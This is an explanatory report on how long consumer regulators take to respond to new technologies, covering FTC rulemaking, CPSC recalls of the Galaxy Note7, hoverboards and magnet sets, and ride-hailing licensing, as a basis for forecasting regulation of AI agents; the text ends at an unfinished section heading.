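# How long consumer regulators take to respond to new technologies, and what that suggests for AI agents

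## How consumer regulators act and how their delay is measured

Consumer regulators are public bodies that can act against firms for unsafe products or for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. Most of the products and services they oversee need no permission before sale, so regulators usually respond after a new scooter, app or subscription is on the market, with a warning, a recall, a lawsuit or a new rule. Regulatory lag is the time that response takes. The newest of these products are consumer AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a person, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. How regulators will treat them is mostly still open, but a forecast can start from the record of how long regulators took to respond to earlier technologies.

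Most writing on the subject discusses two ideas. The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. The Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, is that a technology is easiest to control while it is new and its effects are hard to foresee, but has become difficult to change by the time those effects are clear. Neither idea specifies how long the delay is. Measuring it requires deciding which kind of response counts and what date to measure from.

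### The regulators and their tools

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy. The Consumer Product Safety Commission covers household goods that can injure people. The Food and Drug Administration covers food, medicines, medical devices and tobacco products, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration covers road safety, including defects in cars. Each state also has an attorney general, who can sue under the state's own consumer law without waiting for a federal agency to act. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority enforces both consumer and competition law. In the European Union, national consumer authorities do most of the enforcing and coordinate on cases that cross borders, while separate data-protection authorities police the use of personal data.

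A consumer regulator's quickest response is to publish guidance, which states how the agency interprets existing law. In August 2026, for instance, the FTC proposed a policy on retailers that set prices by estimating what each shopper will pay. Durbin (2026) reported in *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* that the agency allowed 30 days for comment. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency had no authority to ban the practice in all circumstances, but that firms that hide it could be breaking the existing law against deception. Even this proposal came 19 months after the agency's preliminary report on the subject.

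A demand for information is nearly as quick, since the agency does not yet have to show that anyone broke the law. The FTC uses civil investigative demands, which, like subpoenas, compel the recipient to hand over documents or testify. Many of these demands lead to no enforcement action. A recall or stop order goes further, because it takes a product off the market or halts a practice. Most American product recalls are formally voluntary, although firms agree to them under pressure. If a firm refuses, the agency has to prove its case, which can take far longer.

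Lawsuits vary widely in length, as docket dates in the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), a notice about subscription marketing, illustrate. The agency filed and settled its case against Chegg, an online education company, within 2025. Its case against Amazon ran from June 2023 to September 2025. Its case against Match Group, the dating-app company, began in 2019 and reached a proposed settlement only in August 2025.

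Regulations, which bind a whole industry, usually take years. Statutes also need a legislature's attention, so they tend to take longer, but not always. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a US Senate committee investigation that began in 2009 into firms that enrolled online shoppers in membership clubs using card details passed on by other retailers. Congress banned the practice in December 2010. In a similar Canadian case, cable companies began billing customers by default for extra channels in January 1995, and legislation against it did not pass until 1999. The FTC's attempt to cover subscriptions by regulation, described below, has taken longer than either.

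### Why a regulator can act before there is a rule

These agencies can all act on a new product without a law that names it. The FTC's main statute bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", whatever the technology. Congress added this ban in 1938 (FTC 2003). A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Under the FTC's policy statement, deception must involve a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer. The European Union and Britain have similar general bans on unfair commercial practices.

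Subscriptions are an example of how the FTC uses its general power. A "negative option" is any sales term that lets the seller treat a customer's silence as acceptance, such as a free trial that turns into a monthly charge unless the customer cancels. The United States had no federal statute aimed mainly at such offers until the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010, but a January 2009 report by FTC staff already cited 14 cases, the oldest from 1996. ROSCA covers only internet sales, and in 2018 the agency used its general power to bring two more cases against sellers who had used neither the internet nor the telephone.

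Because the ban is general, each case has to establish afresh what the advertisement said, what consumers took it to mean and how the business behaved. The monetary remedies are also weaker. For years courts let the FTC recover consumers' losses under section 13(b) of its statute, which provides for injunctions, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the section does not allow this. A firm that breaks a specific rule, or ROSCA, faces civil penalties and claims for redress. A general power also allows a quick response only if officials are willing to use it. By the FTC's own account, in the 1990s it almost entirely avoided using its power over unfair practices, after earlier overuse had provoked a backlash.

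So a technology can prompt an early lawsuit but a late regulation, and a single figure for the delay would leave one of them out.

### Milestones and the choice of starting date

Six dates or situations are enough to compare very different products. The table defines them and applies them to an invented product, a battery-heated scarf that sells slowly for years and then becomes fashionable.

| Milestone | What counts | Heated scarf | Lag from first sale | Lag from mass use |
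|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | The public in a given country can first buy or use the product | January 2012 | – | – |
| Mass use | About one in ten adults, or a comparable share of the intended users, have used it | January 2019 | 7 years | – |
| First notice | A regulator's first public warning, guidance, inquiry or demand for information about the technology | January 2018 | 6 years | 1 year *before* |
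| First enforcement | The first order to stop, complaint, recall, fine or settlement aimed at a named firm | July 2019 | 7.5 years | 6 months |
| Specific rule | The first binding law or regulation written for the technology takes effect | January 2022 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Standing outcome | What remains in force after court challenges, withdrawals and changes of government | The recall stands; a court struck down the rule in 2023 | – | – |

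Accurate measurements of the same delay can differ widely depending on when the count starts. A regulator's recall of a scarf that burns people came seven and a half years after the first sale but six months after mass use began. The first warning came a year before mass use.

Delay is measured from a product's first sale unless a lag is labelled as starting from mass use. First sale is the default because a press release or shop listing usually gives its date, but it makes regulators look slow when a product takes years to catch on. Mass use is fairer to regulators in those cases, but it depends on surveys that may not exist for the right year, and it leaves out people hurt early on. A demand for information counts as notice rather than enforcement because the firm that receives one may never face a charge.

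### Base rates and unfinished cases

A base rate is how often, or how soon, something happened in comparable past cases. The set of cases judged comparable is the reference class, and choosing it takes most of the judgment. For the scarf, the reference class could be all products with lithium batteries, all clothing, or all goods that caused burns. These might give quite different base rates, and no calculation can determine which is right.

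A technology that has been on sale for six years with no specific rule is a censored case, meaning that the delay is known only to exceed six years. The rule may come next year or never. Leaving out censored cases makes regulators look faster than they are, because the slowest responses are the most likely to be left out.

Suppose there are five technologies. Three got a specific rule, after 3, 5 and 8 years. Two still have none, after 6 and 10 years. The median of the three finished cases is 5 years. The standard correction, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, comes from medical research, where it tracks how many patients are still alive. It keeps each unfinished case in the count for as long as anyone has observed it. At each date on which a rule arrives, one multiplies the share still without a rule by

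1 − (rules arriving at that date ÷ cases still under observation just before it).

At year 3 the share falls to 4/5, or 0.8. At year 5 it falls to 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6. The case observed for six years then drops out, leaving two under observation, so at year 8 the share falls to 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3. This is the first time it falls below one half, so the median is 8 years instead of 5. There are too few cases to rely much on either number, but the direction of the error is reliable.

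### How long American rules take

The best large-sample evidence covers only the last stage of the process, from an agency's proposed rule to its final rule. Under notice and comment, the ordinary American procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites the public to respond, and then publishes a final version. Many legal scholars hold that this procedure has "ossified" since the 1970s, meaning that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many requirements that agencies cannot finish necessary rules in a reasonable time and often avoid trying.

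In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee tested the claim that rulemaking has slowed, using all the notice-and-comment rules they could find from the Department of the Interior between 1950 and 1990, 2,718 final rules in total. Interior's work on public lands, national parks and endangered species is quite different from consumer protection, but the data cover enough years to compare rulemaking before and after the supposed slowdown. Of the proposals from 1975 or earlier that became rules, about 80 percent did so within 200 days and 90 percent within a year. Of those from 1976 on, about 40 percent did so within 200 days and 65 percent within a year, and it took roughly two years to reach 90 percent.

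Although rulemaking had slowed, the Yackees judged the evidence of ossification weak overall. The number of rules issued rose by more than half between the two periods, and the share of proposals that became rules fell only from nearly 89 to nearly 88 percent. Only 17 rules took five years or more. The Yackees also pointed out that agencies had begun to explain their decisions. The average proposed rule from the National Park Service grew from 1,161 words to 3,206, and agencies now answered public comments at length in final rules, where they had once dismissed them in a sentence. The speed figures cover only finished rules. Agencies did not report withdrawals reliably enough to date them, so the Yackees left withdrawn proposals out of the timing analysis instead of treating them as censored.

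Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that they had tested the wrong rules. He argued that ossification affects the hundred or so "economically significant" rules that agencies issue each year, where the stakes are high and opponents are ready to sue, and that nobody believes routine rules are ossified. He also objected that they started measuring too late. Courts reject proposals that fail to foreshadow the final rule or disclose the data behind it, so agencies do most of the work before they propose anything. He cited a study by Wendy Wagner and colleagues of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules, which took about four years on average before the proposal and one and a half after it.

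From that ratio Pierce inferred that most of Interior's two-year rules had really taken six to eight years. This seems to me the weakest step in his reply[...]

Pierce's calculation applies a ratio from contested air-pollution rules to a set of mostly routine ones, which he says are not ossified. His main point does not depend on that calculation, and the Yackees' own data lend that point some support. After 1974, the Fish and Wildlife Service finalized virtually all rules unrelated to endangered species within a year of proposing them, compared with a little under 60 percent of its endangered-species rules, which are often politically charged. Pierce conceded that the evidence on major rules is thin, since most studies look at one or a few of them.

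The figures for Interior and the Environmental Protection Agency are compatible because they cover different sets of rules and Wagner's count starts well before the proposal. Neither count starts at first sale, so both leave out the years when a product is on sale but no agency has begun writing a rule.

### Why the FTC is slower still

When the FTC writes rules against unfair or deceptive practices, the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 usually requires a more demanding procedure than ordinary notice and comment. *Hybrid Rulemaking Procedures of the Federal Trade Commission* (1979), a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that studies how agencies work, describes the added requirements, which include oral hearings and a chance for parties to rebut one another's submissions. Congress added more steps in 1980, when many members thought the FTC had overreached.

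Lubbers (2016), in *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, found that the agency took an average of almost six years to make a rule under Magnuson-Moss and less than one year under the ordinary procedure, according to Mondaq's *The FTC's Magnuson-Moss Rulemaking Process Still an Uphill Climb*. The difference in procedure does not explain all of that gap. The faster group includes rules on children's online privacy and financial privacy that Congress had specifically told the agency to write, which settled much of the argument over whether there should be a rule.

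Six years is still a long time. The Yackees proposed that rulemaking would certainly count as ossified if a significant number of rules took five years. Their baseline came partly from the FTC itself, which in the 1960s generally took one to two years to go from proposal to final rule. By their test, Interior's rulemaking is not ossified, but the FTC's rulemaking under Magnuson-Moss appears to be.

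In July 2021 the commission voted along party lines to simplify the parts of the procedure it controls, as American Action Forum's *Primer* describes. It could not waive the steps Congress had written into the statute, and one of those steps undid its most prominent consumer rule.

### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC has had a rule on negative options since 1973. It covers only plans of the book-club type, in which the seller announces each item and ships it unless the customer declines, and in 2024 the agency's staff estimated that just 25 sellers fell under it. The FTC opened a review in May 2009 and closed it in July 2014 without changes, because it thought ROSCA and its telemarketing rule might prove adequate. Complaints continued, and in October 2019 it published an advance notice, which invites comment before any rule is proposed. The proposal followed in April 2023 and drew more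 than 16,000 comments. The final rule, published in November 2024, covered every kind of negative option in every medium. Sellers would have to disclose the terms, obtain express consent and provide a simple way to cancel, which Rijo summarizes as cancellation at least as easy as sign-up.

The rule was published 571 days after it was proposed, a little over five years after the advance notice, and fifteen and a half years after the 2009 review began. A study that measured from the proposal would record the rule as fairly quick.

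Industry groups sued at once and won because the FTC had not published a required preliminary regulatory analysis. The agency must publish one for any amendment likely to have an annual economic effect of at least $100 million, setting out the need for the rule, its objectives, the alternatives and a first estimate of costs and benefits. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that the FTC did not prepare the analysis because it initially put the effect below that threshold. The hearing's presiding officer later found that the effect would exceed $100 million. The commission accepted the finding but issued the rule without the analysis, according to Mayer Brown's *Click-to-Cancelled! Eighth Circuit Vacates Federal Trade Commission’s Revised Negative Option Rule* (2025). On July 8, 2025, the Eighth Circuit vacated the whole rule in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025).

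Party politics explains less of this than one might expect. The commission had adopted the rule by three votes to two, with both Republicans against. But after Republicans took control, the commission defended the whole rule in court, according to Covington's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule* (2025).

Rijo writes that the rule never took effect, but the FTC gives an effective date of January 14, 2025, with compliance deferred for certain parts, eventually to July 14. By the FTC's dates, the rule met the "specific rule" milestone but stopped meeting it 175 days later, six days before firms had to comply in full. The standing outcome is the 1973 rule, together with ROSCA and the general ban. This is a good reason to record the standing outcome separately, since a count of rules issued would include this one as a success.

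The FTC continued to bring cases regardless, beginning five over negative options and approving six settlements between January 2025 and March 2026. Complaints rose from about 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. In April 2020, more than four years before the federal rule, Visa imposed its own requirements on merchants offering free trials. Several states also have laws on automatic renewal, and New York City adopted a click-to-cancel rule that was due to apply from October 1, 2026, according to *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026).

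The federal process started over in March 2026, when the FTC published a new advance notice. The notice contains no draft text (Regulatory Oversight, *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking*, 2026) and asks whether a new rule is necessary at all. Comments closed on April 13, and no proposal appears to have followed by late 2026. Any eventual rule may also face a broader challenge. *General Rulemaking Grants and the Federal Trade Commission* (Katz, George and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal campaign against agencies' open-ended powers to make rules, with the FTC's as its leading target. The FTC can build on the record from its last attempt, which could save time. If it moved only as fast as it did between 2019 and 2024, a final rule would arrive in the spring of 2031.

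## Hoverboards, exploding phones and magnet sets

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) already had the power to recall phones, scooters and magnets when new versions of all three began injuring people. It still took 27 days to announce the recall of a Samsung phone, about 13 months to recall hoverboards, and roughly 13 years to put in place a rule on magnet sets that survived in court. The number of sellers and their willingness to stop selling explain most of the difference.

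### The Galaxy Note7

Samsung put the Galaxy Note7 on sale on August 19, 2016. Within weeks, some of its lithium-ion batteries had overheated and caught fire. Good Morning America reported that Samsung acknowledged a battery problem in early September and tried to run its own exchange program outside CPSC's recall process, but changed its approach about a week later. On September 9, CPSC told owners to turn the phones off and stop charging them. The same day, Samsung (2016) announced that it was working with CPSC on a voluntary plan to speed up a recall. About one million phones were recalled on September 15. By then Samsung had received 92 reports of overheating in the United States, 26 of burns and 55 of property damage, according to CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2016).

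Samsung was the only manufacturer, and it had obvious commercial reasons to recall phones that could catch fire. Each phone had an identification number that its owner could check on Samsung's website. The recall also went through the agency's Fast Track program, in which a firm that promptly proposes a recall avoids a formal staff finding that its product is hazardous.

The first remedy failed, however, which suggests that the cause of the defect was harder to identify than the affected model. In its September 9 warning, CPSC (2016) was still working out whether a replacement Note7 would be acceptable. The recall six days later offered one with a different battery, but some of the replacements overheated too. On October 13 Samsung and the agency extended the recall to every Note7, about 1.9 million phones in all.

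The incident counts are also less exact than they look. CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016) lists 96 reports of overheating, but 23 of them are new since September, so only 73 of the original 92 remain. Reported burns fell from 26 to 13. The agency gave no reason, but Samsung may have investigated and rejected some of the early claims.

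### Hoverboards

Hoverboards, which are self-balancing two-wheeled scooters, were a popular gift in the 2015 holiday season. They ran on lithium-ion batteries and came from many small importers under many brands. By December 2015, CPSC was investigating hoverboard fires. It received 52 reports of them from 24 states between December 1 and February 17, and the fires destroyed two homes and a car, according to Fox News' *Regulators warn hoverboard manufacturers, retailers to make sure toy is safe* (2016). *CPSC Issues Notice on Hoverboards* (In Compliance Magazine) puts the property damage at more than $2 million.

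In February 2016 UL, a private organization that tests products and writes safety standards, published UL 2272, a set of requirements for the boards' electrical systems. On February 18 the agency's acting head of compliance, Howell (2016), wrote to manufacturers, importers and retailers urging them to comply. The standard was voluntary, although people often describe the letter as making it mandatory. But the agency threatened to seize or recall boards that did not meet it.

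Some firms were at least slow to react, since the models that CPSC later recalled stayed on sale until May. On July 6, 2016, ten firms recalled about 501,000 boards. CPSC's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016) cites at least 99 reports of battery packs overheating, sparking, smoking, catching fire or exploding. Swagway recalled 267,000 of the boards, and a clothing company in Miami recalled 800. At the agency's request, Alibaba also began requiring safety certificates for hoverboards that other sellers listed on its sites.

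Owners can lose the remedy offered in a recall if the firm closes. Hoverboard LLC offered to replace 70,000 boards but has since gone out of business, so CPSC's *Hoverboard LLC Recalls Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Due to Fire Hazard* (2016) now lists no available remedy.

The agency continued to rely on the voluntary standard. Kaye (2018), in a letter that replaced Howell's, warned that the compliance office might treat any board that failed UL 2272 as a "substantial product hazard", the legal ground for ordering a recall. In December 2022 CPSC sent a similar warning to more than 2,000 manufacturers and importers of hoverboards, e-scooters and e-bikes. Relying on the standard gave the agency something close to a rule within about eight months of first sale, far sooner than it could have written one, but it has to pursue separately each seller who ignores the standard.

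### Magnet sets

Magnet sets are collections of small, very strong magnetic balls or cubes, often a hundred or more, that people arrange into shapes. They have sold in significant numbers in the United States since 2009. A child who swallows two of the magnets can be severely injured, because they pull together through the walls of the intestine and cut off blood to the tissue between them.

A mandatory standard already banned small, powerful magnets from toys for children under 14, but most sellers could avoid it by marketing their magnet sets to adults. The federal appeals court decision in *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (10th Cir. 2016) describes what the agency did next. In 2011 its staff sent notices of noncompliance to firms whose labels or marketing appealed to children, and warned others. Injuries continued, and in May 2012 the agency required the thirteen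 leading distributors to report what they knew about the hazard. By July, ten of them had agreed to stop importing and distributing the sets. The agency filed administrative complaints against the other three, and all but Zen Magnets, a Colorado company, eventually settled.

In September 2012, the agency proposed a rule that would extend the toy standard's limits to magnet sets sold to adults. It published the final version in October 2014, and the rule took effect on April 1, 2015. Zen sued, and on November 22, 2016, a divided panel of the Tenth Circuit struck it down.

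The court objected mainly to how the agency had estimated the rule's benefits. CPSC used data from January 2009 to June 2012 to predict that the rule would prevent about 900 injuries a year. But sales had since fallen from a total of 2.7 million sets between 2009 and 2012 to fewer than 25,000 a year, and injuries had fallen too. The agency's enforcement had left fewer injuries for a rule to prevent, and it had not explained why the earlier injury rate still applied. Only nine of the 86 emergency-room reports behind the estimate definitely involved magnet sets, so the true figure could have been anywhere between 90 and 900. The court also faulted the agency for ignoring the sets' use in teaching and research.

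Nearly six years passed before another rule took effect. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022) covers magnetic jewelry and desk toys as well as magnet sets, and exempts products sold solely to educators, researchers and industrial users for teaching, research or industrial use. The agency proposed the rule in January 2022 and published it that September after a unanimous vote, and it took effect on October 21. Only about eight months of the gap fell between proposal and publication, which fits Pierce's argument that agencies do most of the work on a contested rule before proposing it.

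This time the agency based its main estimate only on injuries that it could link to the products covered. It estimated more than 700 medically treated injuries a year, costing society $51.8 million, against costs of $2 million to $35 million for the rule. The Tenth Circuit upheld the rule in March 2025 in *MagnetSafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025). The court made one bad mistake, although the outcome did not depend on it. It wrote that nearly 10 percent of the children in a study of roughly 600 cases died, when the study found that 9.6 percent had complications such as a perforated bowel. When CPSC announced the 2022 rule, it knew of seven deaths in total, two of them outside the United States.

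### What happened to injuries without a rule

Injuries rose after the court struck down the first rule. Excluding products that the rule would clearly not have covered, CPSC estimates that emergency rooms treated about 2,300 magnet ingestions a year from 2010 to 2013, 1,300 a year from 2014 to 2016 and 2,400 a year from 2017 to 2021. The research letter *Pediatric Magnet Ingestions After Federal Rule Changes, 2009-2019* (Flaherty, Buchmiller and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in children's visits, which rose faster from 2017 to 2019 than from 2009 to 2012.

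Poison centers recorded a much larger swing. Average yearly cases fell by 33 percent after the sets left the market and rose by 444 percent once they returned, according to Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Calls to Poison Centers about High-Powered Magnets Increased by 444%* (2021). Calls depend partly on whether parents and doctors have heard of the danger, so I put more weight on the emergency-room figures, which suggest cases rose by somewhat more than 80 percent.

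The data leave some doubt that a rule is uniquely effective, although Alexander Hoehn-Saric, the agency's chair at the time, wrote in *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric on Vote to Issue a Final Rule* that they removed "any doubt." Both sets of emergency-room figures come from the same national sample of hospitals, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In about three-quarters of the cases, nobody recorded what kind of product the magnet came from, and only 65 of the 1,184 hospital records identified a magnet set. Flaherty and colleagues found that visits began to fall in 2012, when the agency was pressing distributors to stop selling magnet sets. The rule did not take effect until 2015, so the low years reflect both enforcement and the rule.

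Other explanations for the later rise are possible but look weaker. Industry groups argued in court that children were swallowing more small objects of every kind. The Tenth Circuit replied that the increase for magnets began in 2017, before the general one. Better reporting could explain some of the rise, but probably not the change in severity. *Magnet Ingestions in Children Presenting to Emergency Departments in the United States* (2020) reports a fivefold increase after 2017 in cases where a child had swallowed several magnets and needed a higher level of care. Weak refrigerator magnets would seldom make such care necessary.

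The international evidence is more limited. BMJ Group's *Thousands of young children worldwide still swallowing magnets despite increased regs* reports that bans were associated with fewer cases in a review of 96 studies. The review, *Paediatric magnet ingestion persists worldwide despite increasing regulatory policies* (2025), concludes that there is too little data to judge any single type of regulation.

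Putting the sets back on sale probably led to more injuries among children. It is much less certain whether keeping them off the market required a rule or only continued pressure on sellers. None of the American figures go past 2021, so they cannot show whether the 2022 rule has helped.

### Why the recalls were quicker than the rule

The magnet case allows a fairly clean comparison between distributors that stopped selling and one that didn't, because the product and the agency were the same. Ten distributors stopped within about two months of the agency's demand for information. The one that refused to stop got the rule overturned more than four years later.

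To issue a safety rule, CPSC needs proof that would satisfy a court, which it doesn't need for an agreement with a willing firm. By statute, it must estimate the risk, the number of products affected, the public's need for them, and the rule's effect on their price and availability. It must then show that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs and that no less burdensome requirement would be adequate. Anyone the rule adversely affects can ask a court to review these findings.

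Sellers also had different reasons to resist. Samsung could hope to fix its batteries and keep selling phones. The magnets' strength was part of their appeal, so making them safe meant selling a different product.

The agency could not have relied on recalls alone, because a recall covers one firm's product after people have bought it and does not stop another firm from selling a copy. By 2018 most sellers had moved online, and a contractor counted 69 on internet platforms. Two years later only nine of those 69 still sold magnet sets, but 29 new sellers had appeared.

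### The agency in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 magnet case also dealt with whether the president may remove CPSC's commissioners without cause. The Tenth Circuit upheld their protection from removal, although the government had told the court after oral argument that it now considered that protection unconstitutional. Two months later President Trump removed the three Democratic commissioners, and in July the Supreme Court let the removals take effect while the litigation continued. By the end of August, Peter Feldman, the acting chairman, was the only commissioner left.

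The commission regained a quorum on September 8, 2026, when Brien Lorenze joined Feldman and Karen Sessions, who had taken office in August, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* describes more than a year of cuts and former staff who fear that the agency is weaker than ever. But in October 2026 CPSC publicized a report by its inspector general that credited Feldman with progress on long-standing management problems. Both accounts could be true, since a better-managed agency can still have too few people. The same month, CPSC (2026) announced that Feldman's priorities were criminal enforcement against trade fraud and dangerous products.

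A missing quorum probably hinders rulemaking more than recalls, because commissioners must vote on rules, while compliance staff can negotiate recalls. Staff cuts would slow both.

### The three products on the milestones

Lags in the table run from first sale.

| Milestone | Galaxy Note7 | Hoverboards | Magnet sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | August 19, 2016 | June 2015 (recalled models) | 2009 |
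| Mass use | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| First notice | September 9, 2016 (3 weeks) | December 2015 (6 months) | 2011 (about 2 years) |
| First enforcement | September 15, 2016 (27 days) | July 6, 2016 (13 months) | July 2012 (about 3 years) |
| Specific rule | None; sales ended in October 2016 | None by December 2022 (more than 7 years) | April 1, 2015 (about 6 years) |
| Standing outcome | Every phone recalled | Recalls, plus a voluntary standard backed by threats | First rule struck down in 2016; second in force since October 2022 and upheld in March 2025 |

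The July 2012 date for magnets is when the agency first acted against the sets themselves rather than their marketing to children. None of these products came close to being used by one in ten American adults, so the agency acted before mass use every time. Hoverboards had no specific rule by the end of the study period, so they are a censored case for that measure. The Note7 is technically censored too, but it left the market within two months, so it is almost no help in estimating how long a rule takes. It was also a faulty model of a familiar device, so it is the weakest of the three as a guide to how regulators treat new technology.

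## Ride-hailing

Companies can sell a phone or a magnet set without permission, but most American cities have required a license to carry passengers for money since the 1930s. When Uber started in San Francisco in June 2010, regulators could therefore order it to stop. They did so within four months, but Uber kept operating. In September 2013, California created a new kind of license for the fastest-growing part of Uber's business. The FTC, which has no authority over who may carry passengers, brought its first case against Uber in January 2017.

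### The orders to stop

Uber began as UberCab, an app for summoning limousines. In California, cities license taxis, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses limousines, which passengers must book in advance. Taxi drivers complained that a car summoned by phone a few minutes ahead was really a hailed taxi. In October 2010, San Francisco's transport agency and the CPUC both ordered UberCab to stop (Flores and Rayle, 2017, *How cities use regulation for innovation*). The city argued that the name showed it was a taxi company, so Uber dropped "Cab". The CPUC objected that the company had no limousine permit, though its drivers did.

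Flores and Rayle found no evidence that the CPUC tried to enforce its order. The service was small, the agency had more pressing work, and Uber had a reasonable argument that prearranged rides in licensed limousines were legal. By October 2012, Uber had expanded to nearly a dozen cities, according to Insurance Journal's *San Francisco's Car-Sharing Taxi Services Flourish Despite Regulators* (2012).

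Two other San Francisco companies, Sidecar and Lyft, went further that year by letting people without any commercial license carry passengers in their own cars. Sidecar launched in June and Lyft in August. Both relied on an exemption for carpooling, which covers work-related trips that are incidental to the driver's own journey and not mainly for profit. Sidecar made passengers enter a destination so that it could claim the driver was already going that way, and both companies called the payments donations. Jack Hagan, CPUC's head of enforcement, disagreed, saying that a car went from one place to another and "money is exchanged."

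Uber asked CPUC to shut down its new rivals. When that did not happen, Uber added a cheaper service, UberX, which later used ordinary drivers too. CPUC ordered Lyft and Sidecar to stop in August 2012, but they also carried on. On November 14, CPUC fined all three companies $20,000 each. The violations it cited included having no proof of liability insurance on file and failing to test drivers for drugs and alcohol (CPUC, 2012). Early in 2013, its enforcement staff settled with all three, allowing them to operate under interim safety conditions while the commission wrote rules.

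### California's new license

CPUC opened its rulemaking on December 20, 2012, and adopted the rules nine months later. Uber argued that it was not a passenger carrier and that laws protecting internet services barred CPUC from regulating it. CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) rejected both arguments, along with the carpooling defense. CPUC then used a broad statutory power to create a category, the transportation network company, for firms whose apps connect passengers with drivers who use their own cars.

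Only the company had to obtain the permit. Exempting its drivers was probably the most valuable concession, because the business depended on many casual drivers who would never have applied for a limousine permit.

In return, each company had to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance per incident, whether or not the driver's own policy was adequate. The insurance applied while drivers were "providing TNC services", which left it unclear whether it covered a driver who had the app on but no passenger. CPUC soon reconsidered its insurance rules, partly because of a fatal accident involving a driver who was waiting for a request, according to JD Supra's *CPUC wants to revisit rideshare insurance*. The legislature passed a law on ride-hailing insurance in 2014.

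Before a driver's first trip, the company had to run a national criminal background check using the driver's Social Security number. A conviction within the past seven years for violence, theft, fraud, a sexual offense or drunk driving, among other crimes, disqualified the driver. The decision did not require fingerprint checks, which later became the main point of dispute in Texas. Drivers had to be at least 21, and companies had to check their driving records every quarter. The decision is inconsistent about how many penalty points a driver could have, allowing two in one passage and three in another.

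Each car had to pass a 19-point inspection of its brakes, steering, tires, seat belts and other parts before its first trip and every year afterward. The company could do the inspection itself.

These rules covered UberX but not Uber's original limousine service, which the commission left for a later phase. They also put the services under the state's authority rather than the city's. Three months earlier, in June 2013, Los Angeles had ordered all three companies to stop, as LAist's *LA sides with taxi companies* reported.

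Nine months is very quick compared with the FTC's record or the magnet rule. CPUC already had the power to create license categories, so it did not have to wait for a statute. The firms also had much less reason to fight, because CPUC's rule legalized what it had fined Uber, Lyft and Sidecar for doing, whereas the magnet rule would have ended Zen Magnets' main business.

Uber was also easier to discipline once it had a license that could be suspended. In January 2016 the CPUC fined an Uber subsidiary $7.6 million for failing to comply with reporting requirements, and gave it 30 days to pay before its license would be suspended (CPUC 2016). The 2010 order carried no comparable threat in practice.

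### The spread to other states

Colorado passed the first state statute on ride-hailing in 2014, and nearly every other state followed within three years. The count below combines Xconomy's *Battle to Regulate Uber, Lyft Moves From City Halls to State Capitols*, which lists states by year, with two publications from the Texas A&M Transportation Institute, *Uber, Lyft and other TNCs* (2016) and *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*.

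| Date | States with a ride-hailing statute |
|---|---|
| End of 2013 | 0 (California had CPUC's rules) |
| End of 2014 | 3 |
| Partway through 2015 | 18 |
| Mid-2016 | About two-thirds of states |
| June 2017 | 48, plus the District of Columbia |

The totals include some laws that regulate very little. Washington is one of the 18, but its statute covered little more than insurance and left most regulation to cities.

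Many of the statutes also took power from cities. *Uber State Interference* (2018), by NELP, a workers' rights group critical of the companies, counts 41 states that removed some or all local authority. Those laws differ widely. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Gig Economy*, Florida barred local governments from regulating the companies or their drivers, while Hawaii barred them only from regulating the drivers' insurance.

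### London and the European Union

Transport for London, which regulates the city's taxis and minicabs, licensed Uber in 2012 under its existing category of minicab operator. In September 2017 it refused to renew the license, finding that Uber was not "fit and proper" to hold one. It cited the company's approach to reporting serious crimes and to drivers' medical and criminal-record checks, as well as Greyball, software that could block officials from full access to the app.

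More than 800,000 people signed a petition against the decision. Transport for London did not reverse it, but Uber could keep operating while it appealed. In June 2018 a court gave Uber a 15-month license, after the company had changed its practices and accepted that the refusal had been justified. The regulator refused again in November 2019, after finding that unauthorized drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber appealed and won an 18-month license in September 2020. In March 2022 the regulator itself granted Uber a 30-month license.

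Uber never had to leave London, so the 2017 refusal to renew its license should not be counted as a ban. In practice it worked more like probation, with short licenses and a regulator that could refuse the next one.

A taxi drivers' association in Barcelona sued Uber in 2014 for unfair competition over UberPop, a service that used non-professional drivers. Uber said it only provided an online service connecting drivers and passengers, which would have given it some protection from national licensing rules under EU law. On December 20, 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Uber was providing a transport service. The court reasoned that the drivers would not have been in the market without the app, and that Uber had decisive influence over the conditions under which they worked, including the maximum fare.

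The CPUC had rejected much the same argument four years earlier. The European ruling left each member state free to decide how to regulate Uber, so one country could license it while another prohibited it.

### Did Uber grow too big to ban?

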